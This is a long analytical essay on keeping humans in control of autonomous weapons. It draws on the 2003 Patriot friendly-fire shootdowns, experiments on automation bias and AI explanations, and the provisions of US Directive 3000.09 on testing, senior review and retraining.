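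Trusting the computer quickly would make sense in a war with heavy missile attacks. If an enemy fired 200 missiles while 50 friendly aircraft were in the air, mistaking 0.1 per cent of the aircraft for missiles would produce an average of 0.05 false alarms, compared with 200 real ones. The Defense Science Board accepted that largely automatic operation would be needed against such attacks, but judged it poorly suited to Iraq.

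### A written rule that surprised its users

The Patriot computer did what its programmers had specified when it labelled the Tornado a missile. Someone could have proved mathematically that the software followed its criteria, and the aircraft would still have been lost, because the criteria were too broad for where the system was deployed. Systems that don't learn can also produce surprises of this kind.

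Scharre borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow to describe a failure in which parts of a complex system interact in a way nobody anticipated, too quickly for people to respond. The Tornado's loss involved broad criteria, a faulty transponder, missing equipment and a crew trained to trust the computer. A change in any one of these might have saved the aircraft. Testers who examined the Patriot computer alone would have missed most of them.

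Written rules made the accident easier to investigate, because the British board could identify the criteria that had misled the crew and ask for tighter ones. A learned recogniser might have had no such criteria to find. Patriot's history is a reason to expect surprises from rule-based weapons too, but it does not show that machine learning adds no difficulty.

The operators themselves must also understand the rule. An engineer could have worked out that a descending jet would match the criteria, but the crew needed to know this within a minute. They also needed to know what Iraq was likely to fire and which friendly aircraft were nearby. A general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An Army investigation, which Scharre quotes, criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question", but a crew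 can question a system usefully only if they know what sort of mistake it makes.

### Scharre's case for keeping a person in the loop

Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomy in weapons, concedes that people failed to prevent either shootdown. He values human involvement mainly because people can stop a failure from being repeated. He measures a weapon's danger by the damage it could do before somebody corrects it, which depends on its munitions, its range and how long it operates without approval.

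He illustrates this with three anti-radar weapons that share a faulty seeker. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar a person has chosen, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong target. A Harpy loitering munition searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but can still hit only one object. An autonomous drone carrying several missiles could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles, and all of an army's drones could have the same fault. Scharre therefore wants a person to approve each engagement wherever possible. He accepts a supervised automatic mode when an attack, such as a barrage of rockets, comes too fast for that, but considers the need for fully autonomous weapons much less clear.

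He argues that a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on shooting down aircraft whose transponders had failed. Some evidence supports this. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone. But commanders had already intervened by the time a Patriot shot down the Hornet. Human control at best limited the harm over days, and it did not work within the minute a crew had to act.

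Scharre also thinks that people are less prone to mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But differences between people offer little protection when they all rely on the same kind of machine. In Central Command's account of the Hornet shootdown, operators at two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake together. They presumably did so because they all depended on similar radar data.

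His best example of human judgement comes from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov relied on his own base rate, a sense of what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crew lacked this sort of knowledge. We can't tell from this one case how often other officers would have made the same decision.

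### Cummings's case for certification

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that people perform well enough to be the main safeguard. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she bases her argument on two accidents in which people chose the targets.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a review failed to catch the error.

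In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. They shot down both, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an airborne control aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the F-15s did not know. One investigation identified 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

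Cummings argues that when planners have days or weeks to choose a fixed, well-mapped building, a Tomahawk cruise missile can hit it more accurately than a stressed pilot can. The missile matches the ground below against stored maps and, she writes, does not use machine learning. A moving target that appears suddenly involves far more uncertainty, and people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information. She still thinks people must identify such targets for now, because machine-learning vision systems are worse at it. She cites a model that recognised a school bus in its normal position but not at unusual angles, which are common for vehicles on a battlefield.

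Cummings proposes replacing "meaningful human control", which she considers badly defined, with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior people would certify in advance that a target is lawful and specify the conditions under which a weapon may attack it. The weapon's makers and military buyers would have to prove in rigorous tests that it identifies targets and adapts to changing events better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. She would also end US weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If an autonomous weapon passed such tests, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

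### Each proposal tested on the other's accidents

The embassy bombing is weak evidence for certifying weapons. A Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit the embassy just as precisely. Cummings acknowledges that such weapons still go wrong when people choose the wrong target or enter it incorrectly, and her proposal leaves the choice of target to people. The bombing instead supports better review of targets before launch.

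The Black Hawk accident gives her stronger support, because an accurate recogniser might have distinguished a Black Hawk from a Hind. It is also a problem for Scharre, because the F-15 pilots were the people in the loop and they still shot down both helicopters. Human approval interrupts a run of mistakes only if something makes the person doubt the earlier decision before making the next one.

The Patriot accidents show how difficult it would be to write Cummings's certificate. Patriot would have passed a test against ballistic missiles, which nobody can intercept by hand. But a certificate based on tests against a heavy missile attack would have been misleading in Kuwait, where almost everything in the sky was friendly. A useful certificate would have had to specify the mix of air traffic and the expected threats, and require working communications and the correct IFF codes. Someone would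 have had to check those conditions on the night and withdraw the battery's permission to fire if they did not hold. A certificate with such conditions is the kind of limit on use that Scharre wants, and it depends on people who understand it.

The comparison with human performance also depends on how much information and time the people have. A Patriot crew with a full picture of the airspace and ten minutes to decide would be much harder for a machine to beat than the isolated crew of 23 March. If testers compared a weapon only with badly informed people, they could certify it even when giving those people a better radio would have saved more lives.

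Scharre gives some of the best evidence that certification can work well. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more, and that submarine did not have the programme's certificate. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to all autonomous weapons. Unlike the sea, an enemy can also adapt to defeat a certified weapon.

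C-RAM, a later American system for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically creates zones around friendly aircraft in which it will not fire, and an operator must still confirm each target. Scharre considers this combination close to ideal. If the zones depended on transponder replies, however, the system would be less reassuring in the Tornado's circumstances, because an aircraft with a dead transponder would not get a zone.

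### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board identified three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the conditions in Iraq. The panel called for fixing the IFF system, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

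The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed satellite radios for battalion command posts, software to better identify and classify objects, and revised procedures. The British, also acting on their board's findings, planned to make the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure and to have each aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after take-off. These measures address specific causes of the Tornado's loss. The satellite radios could also give commanders the information to challenge an alarm.

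The Army claimed that the changes had already improved Patriot's performance but gave no measurements. Scharre writes that the Army has corrected the problems and that operators now practise scenarios like those of 2003. But Hawley, who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the accidents, wrote in 2017 that the Army still did not fully grasp how much Patriot's surroundings differ from those the automatic mode was designed for.

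Years without another Patriot shootdown would not prove much, because batteries seldom operate under as much friendly air traffic as they did in 2003. By the usual rule for test records with no failures, it would take about 61,500 comparable sorties without a loss to show that the rate had fallen below one loss per 20,500 sorties. That is about 50 percent more sorties than were flown in the whole 2003 campaign. Exercises could provide evidence sooner if they included faulty transponders, false tracks and broken communications, and if the Army published how often crews fired at friendly aircraft.

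Other air defences have since fired on friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy Super Hornets that had been mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles, Task & Purpose reports. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian missile and drone attacks, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's announcement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), did not name the weapon, and investigators had not yet established the cause.

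## Experiments on whether people understand and overrule machine advice

The Patriot shootdowns show that misplaced trust in a machine can kill, but they don't show how common such trust is or what reduces it. Experiments can address both questions because researchers know the right answer to each task and control the machine's advice.

People are a poor safeguard if they trust machines too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates aversion with the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme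 stress, rejected its output.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

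Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures and found out each time whether they were right. In ten test rounds, they then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After each answer, an adviser gave its own, and participants could keep theirs or switch. They were told that the adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that it was either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

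Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so if people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. When the adviser was an algorithm, reliance first rose and then fell with the participant's background in AI:

| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | Peak | Switching at the highest level |
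|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The right-hand end of the curve is based on only the 25 of the 9,000 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. Switching also measures how much people relied on the advice, not how often they were wrong. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they switched, while those with the most background were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

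It is hard to say whether participants trusted the adviser too much. They identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft on average, and tossing a coin would have scored 2.5. Suppose a person is right 53 per cent of the time, and an adviser who makes independent mistakes is right 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, one of two things has happened:

- The adviser is right and the person wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.423.
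- The person is right and the adviser wrong, which has a probability of 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.053.

The adviser is therefore right in 89 per cent of disagreements, and the person should give way every time. Someone who is right 77 per cent of the time should still give way, because the adviser would be right in 73 per cent of disagreements. Participants who believed the algorithm had passed extensive tests had good reason to follow it, and they could not know that its answers were random. To decide well, a user needs to know how accurate the machine is in the case at hand and how accurate they are themselves.

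### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice of any kind | 23% | 14% |
| Followed the algorithm when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |

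The last row counts only rounds in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15 to 21 per cent for the public and 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets, don't overlap. This is encouraging for anyone who wants safety to rest on soldiers, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its students about AI and working with machines, and Kahn and colleagues suspect that this helped. Their analysis gives the idea little support, because after controlling for group, participants who knew more about AI were not measurably less likely to follow wrong advice. That result also fits poorly with the 2023 curve, although the analysis tested for a steady trend and could have missed a rise followed by a fall. The cadets differed from the public in other ways. They were volunteers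 from a single American academy who earned a little course credit for taking part, and they took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to care more about testing than about who or what gives the advice, but the "extensively tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. Soldiers who take test results seriously will be safer if the tests match the conditions of use, but more exposed if they don't. The Air Force's target-recognition program, with its 90 per cent confidence, would have misled such soldiers.

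The study also reports that both groups showed the same algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is doubtful. The paper describes these as trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but it seems to have included rounds in which the two agreed. The cadets went through 1,180 easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44 per cent, or 519. The paper counts 516 trials, which is nearly all of them. A cadet who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch, yet would have counted as rejecting correct advice. The finding about automation bias doesn't have this problem, because it counts only participants who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

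In both aircraft experiments, people could change an answer only after receiving advice. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon must also notice a mistake when the machine has raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test whether people would do so.

### Explanations that persuade

A machine can help users judge its advice by giving reasons. DARPA began a four-year research programme on explainable AI in 2017. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) gives the military motive, which is that autonomous systems will be less effective if they can't explain their decisions and actions to users. According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), the goal was to enable users to better understand, trust and manage such systems. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into building models that are easier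 to explain, designing interfaces that present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations. Gunning and Aha want users to trust the systems "appropriately", which requires explanations that lead people to trust the machine less when it is wrong.

Many earlier experiments had found that explaining an AI's advice improves people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments had been much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with AI help 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent, so leaving the decisions to the AI would have given the most accurate results.

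Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument written by a person.

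On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. On the book reviews they helped slightly even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were obvious and people had learned to discount it.

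This pattern would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose people already accept most of the AI's correct answers, and an explanation persuades them to accept 2 per cent more of those and 10 per cent more of its wrong ones.

| Accuracy of the AI | Right answers gained per 100 | Right answers lost per 100 | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 | 0.5 | +1.4 |
| 84% | 1.7 | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 7.5 | −7.0 |

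The explanation helps a little while the AI works well, and does the most harm when conditions change and the AI's accuracy falls to 25 per cent, as it did in the Air Force test. Users may not notice this harm, because a persuasive explanation feels helpful. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw expert-written explanations adjusted to the AI's confidence rated its assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The group that saw explanations was not significantly more accurate.

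### Seeing the formula

Highlighted words may be a poor kind of explanation because they don't show how the model works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of showing people the actual formula. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either these amounts or only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same flats and, in almost every case, the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

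People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The model priced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

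Moyes proposes a test under which a user must be able to say what will cause a weapon to apply force. The people who saw the two-feature formula came closest to meeting it, since they could predict the model best, but this didn't help them notice when the model was wrong. Moyes's test is still useful before an attack, because a commander who knows what triggers the weapon can keep it away from places where the wrong things would trigger it. The experiment gives less reason to expect the same knowledge to help an operator catch a mistake on a screen.

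Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In their fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual flats essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. People who saw the formula could therefore judge an unusual flat when their attention was drawn to it.

### Advice in wartime

Participants in these studies judged one case at a time and risked at most a small bonus. Military advice systems are meant to let each person make more decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the 2026 war against Iran, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. If each person handles a hundred times as many targets, the time to question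 each one may shrink in proportion.

In Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. Lavender did not carry out attacks, so it was not an autonomous weapon system. Early press reports claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on each strike, which would have made mistakes more likely, but the army rejected such accounts. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the claim is probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. If they are right, better training for reviewers would not have solved the problem, because an officer who carefully checked every name against a lax standard would still have approved people who should not have been targets.

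### Knowing why and knowing when

A user can understand a machine by knowing why it gives an answer, or by knowing when its answers are likely to be wrong. Recogniser A makes no mistakes in clear weather but errs on 40 per cent of foggy images, and half the days in the valley are foggy. Suppose its operator errs on 10 per cent of images in any weather. An operator who always accepts the recogniser's answers gets 20 per cent wrong, and one who always ignores them gets 10 per cent wrong. One who accepts them on clear days and ignores them in fog gets only 5 per cent wrong. That operator needs to know that the recogniser is unreliable in fog, but not why. An explanation that outlined a gun barrel on the screen would not show that fog is a problem.

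The philosopher Nathan Wood defends this second kind of understanding. In a 2024 article on explainable AI in the military domain, he criticises the demand for explanations and compares a skilled operator to an animal handler. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but learns from small cues what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. Wood and Andrew Rebera develop the idea in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Operators get to know a system much as they would a new colleague, by learning what it can do and how to tell when it is near its limits. Explanations may help with this learning but can't replace it.

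Wood and Rebera also argue that people notice things that nobody could list in advance. Their example is an enemy soldier bathing or sunning himself. A recogniser may correctly label him a lawful target, but a person may still see a reason to hold fire. This is a good argument for keeping people involved in decisions about whom to attack. It doesn't show that an operator can sense when a recogniser has mistaken a tractor for a tank, and the paper reports no experiments on that.

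Operators have to see a system fail to become familiar with it, and good systems rarely fail. If a recogniser errs once in 100 uses, an operator who has watched it 50 times has only a 40 per cent chance of having seen at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The operator must also find out that it was a mistake. Participants in the review experiment learned the right answer after every judgement, but a drone operator whose target has exploded may never learn what it was. A long run of apparent successes can then lead operators to rely too much on the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, according to which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

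The comparison with animals is also weaker when engineers update the software. A handler's dog changes little from one week to the next. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An operator may then rely on habits learned from the old model, because nothing on the screen shows that the new one fails in different situations. Familiarity is most useful when a model stays unchanged and does a narrow task over a long period. In other cases, the operator also needs an up-to-date record from testers of how often each version fails and in which conditions.

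Explanations still have uses that familiarity can't serve. An engineer who discovers that a model recognises launchers by their wheels can collect better training images, and an investigator may need to know why a weapon attacked a clinic. Both have more time than an operator in the middle of an attack. The Red Cross wants explainability to be a legal requirement. The experiments don't settle whether it should be, because they tested only whether explanations help people make decisions on the spot.

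### Does the work wear away judgement?

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that working with such systems erodes the judgement that human control depends on. If she is right, practice would make operators more comfortable with a weapon but less able to question it. This would be worse than automation bias in a single decision, because operators would gradually lose the skill needed to notice errors. None of the experiments can test her claim. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and researchers would have to follow operators for months or years to detect such erosion.

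Wood and Rebera address a similar worry about the loss of skills. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They argue that a commander should not use an opaque system by default, and should hand over a task only when keeping it would leave too little judgement for later decisions. In their view, a commander who has judgement to spare at the end of the day has delegated too much. They also argue that superiors should take the choice away from officers who can't assess their own limits.

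This rule would keep people in practice, but it has two weaknesses. A commander who plans to use up almost all their capacity for judgement each day has little left for an emergency. The rule also conflicts with the advice to become familiar with the system, because operators can't do that if they use it only as a last resort. Regular exercises with the machine could resolve this conflict if operators also practised the task without it.

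Wood and Rebera admit that they have no sure remedy for a narrower problem. If a system saves a lot of effort, commanders will always hand over the same task first, and people will lose that skill. Missile defence is a likely example. Crews are there mainly to recognise false alarms, but they may seldom identify a missile by hand and so could lose that ability.

### What training and interface design can improve

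Showing people the machine's confidence is among the best-supported ways to help them use its advice. In all three of Bansal's tasks, people who saw the AI's answer with its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. But the researchers had first corrected the confidence scores to match the AI's accuracy on similar material. Scores as inaccurate as the Air Force program's would mislead people instead of helping them.

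Pointing out unusual cases also worked, at least for flats with too many bathrooms, but the researchers already knew which flats were unusual. Software on a weapon would have to find the unusual images itself, and it would miss a good decoy. When it did find an unusual image, the warning could direct an operator's attention to the few cases that most need a person, which matters more as each operator handles more targets.

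Interfaces can ask people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their third experiment, participants who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments did. The researchers also changed other things, such as the amount of training, so the improvement may have had another cause. Answering first is not enough, since participants in the aircraft experiments always did so and still switched to wrong answers. Answering first also takes time, and the Patriot crews had very little.

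Bansal and colleagues tested a more elaborate design in which the AI explained only its own answer when it was confident, but also presented the case for the alternative when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's output independently. A Patriot crew could have done this by calling someone with a list of returning flights, but its communications equipment had not arrived.

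Governments put much of their faith in training. An American-led political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Including realistic machine failures in that training makes sense, because operators would otherwise seldom see one and the Patriot crews had little practice with false alarms. But the West Point study compared cadets with civilians, so it can't show how much any particular course helps. An army could easily find out by choosing half of a class at random to take the course first, then giving everyone the 12-minute aircraft test before the other half begins.

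## US Directive 3000.09, which demands both testing and human judgement

The United States requires both tested machines and trained people before it fields an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the procedure. It covers the design, testing, purchase and use of these weapons, but does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed aircraft. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. When the current text came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

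### The version in force in late 2026

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US legislators, still listed the January 2023 revision as the latest.

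On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the department has finished it since. The department might not announce a new text. In April the Pentagon approved a new doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the procedure, but a newer one may already have replaced it.

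### Which weapons need senior approval

A hypothetical loitering munition spends up to 40 minutes searching 100 square kilometres of semi-desert for tanks. It uses a frozen recognition model and dives on the first tank it finds. An operator chooses the area and can call off the attack while the radio link lasts.

The directive counts a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A munition sent after a column of tanks that the operator has spotted is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that attacks any tank in the area is autonomous. Ukrainian drones that follow a target their pilot has locked on to would be semi-autonomous.

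Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, with three exceptions:

- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction on targets
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The munition attacks tanks and is not defensive, so it needs senior approval. Patriot's automatic mode would probably fall under the first exception if the Army introduced it today, although Patriot has killed friendly airmen. The exception removes only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the system, train its crews and check its legality. But three officials from outside the Army would not have to consider whether the automatic mode was suitable for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

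These categories apply to individual weapons, but software increasingly links several together. One program might pick out a target, a second assign a drone to it and a third steer the drone. Each program could be classed as an aid to the operator even if no person had really chosen the target. CSIS proposes treating such a chain as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul.

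### What the officials must verify

The first review comes before formal development, when much of the munition exists only as a design. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. The Department of Defense asks for plans at the first review and mostly for results at the second:

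| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Developers have demonstrated it with the actual controls, training and doctrine |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | Results from such tests |
| Correcting faults | – | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Monitoring | – | People are in place to notice changes in surroundings, data and use |
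| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against enemies who adapt. Testers would fly the munition over tanks, lorries and tractors, in dust and at dusk, with decoys, camouflage and radio jamming. They would also check its limits, because a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Once an enemy has jammed the link, the munition can only break off. A clock and a position check could enforce the time and area limits, much as the X-62A's safety system enforces a minimum altitude.

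The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk, which it notes a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything. An unintended engagement can be an attack on the wrong object or an attack on the right one that harms more civilians than the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows.

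### How much judgement is appropriate

The directive's best-known provision requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define that phrase. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might satisfy the provision before launch by choosing an area without civilian traffic and limiting the search to 40 minutes. The phrase does not specify how recent the commander's information must be, or whether anyone has to watch the munition after launch.

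The directive also requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained on the system. The training must cover the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The controls must show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, report the system's status, and give a clear way to switch functions off. Commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, which should rule out using a munition in a town if it was tested in semi-desert.

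The directive also requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that depends on how much damage a mistake could do. It does not identify those personnel, so an engineer who can describe the training data might satisfy the requirement even if the operator has no idea why the munition selected a particular vehicle. In the experiments on machine advice, explanations often failed to help people catch errors. The duty to teach operators the system's limitations may therefore protect civilians better than the requirement for explainability.

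The tests and the human judgement depend on each other. Testers can predict how often the recogniser will mistake a tractor for a tank in semi-desert, but the commander has to find out whether farmers will be ploughing there on the day of the attack. If the testers' estimate is wrong, even a careful commander may send the munition into an area that only looks safe. Even a good recogniser may encounter a hundred tractors when the plan assumed none, because the commander's information was out of date.

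The April doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is the department's account of what it does now. It goes further than the directive, which would still allow the three reviewers to approve the munition with nobody in the loop after launch.

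Congress may write the directive's wording on human judgement into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and designs that leave people with "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passes in that form, no defence secretary could drop the requirement just by rewriting the directive, though lawyers would still have to work out what "appropriate" means.

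### Retraining during a campaign

Suppose that in the third week of a war, crews report that the munition flies past tanks hidden under a new kind of netting. The manufacturer adds 3,000 pictures of netted tanks to the training data and has a new model ready in five days. The Department of Defense anticipates such repairs and requires testers to confirm, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data to correct unintended behaviour.

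After the repair, the service must test again to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using simulation and automated tools where feasible. Testers must also look for new operating states, which for the munition might be added to states such as searching, attacking and returning. If the ways it can move between states have changed, the department may require another operational test of the whole system.

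These rules suit conventional software better than a learned recogniser. The retrained munition still searches, attacks and returns, and can switch between these states as before, but the retraining has changed which pictures make it attack. A tester looking for new states would find none, even if the model had begun to mistake tractors under tarpaulins for netted tanks. The general duty to test changes still applies, and a good tester would check for this mistake, but the rule about states would not trigger a full retest.

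The results may also be hard to interpret. Suppose the old model mistook 2 of 500 farm vehicles for tanks, and the new one mistakes 6 of another 500. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still make at least six of the eight mistakes about one time in seven. The tripling of the error rate could easily be chance, or it could be real. The directive gives no rule for deciding whether to collect more pictures while crews go on missing tanks, or to field the new model and accept the risk to farmers.

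Larger changes require both senior reviews again. A modified weapon needs them if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Applied to the munition, this gives clear answers in some cases but not in the most likely one:

| Change to the munition | New senior review? |
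|---|---|
| Repairing a fault in the radio software | Probably not |
| Retraining on netted tanks in the same terrain | Unclear, since the model and the enemy's countermeasures have both changed |
| Adding lorry-mounted rocket launchers as targets | Yes, unless the first approval covered them |
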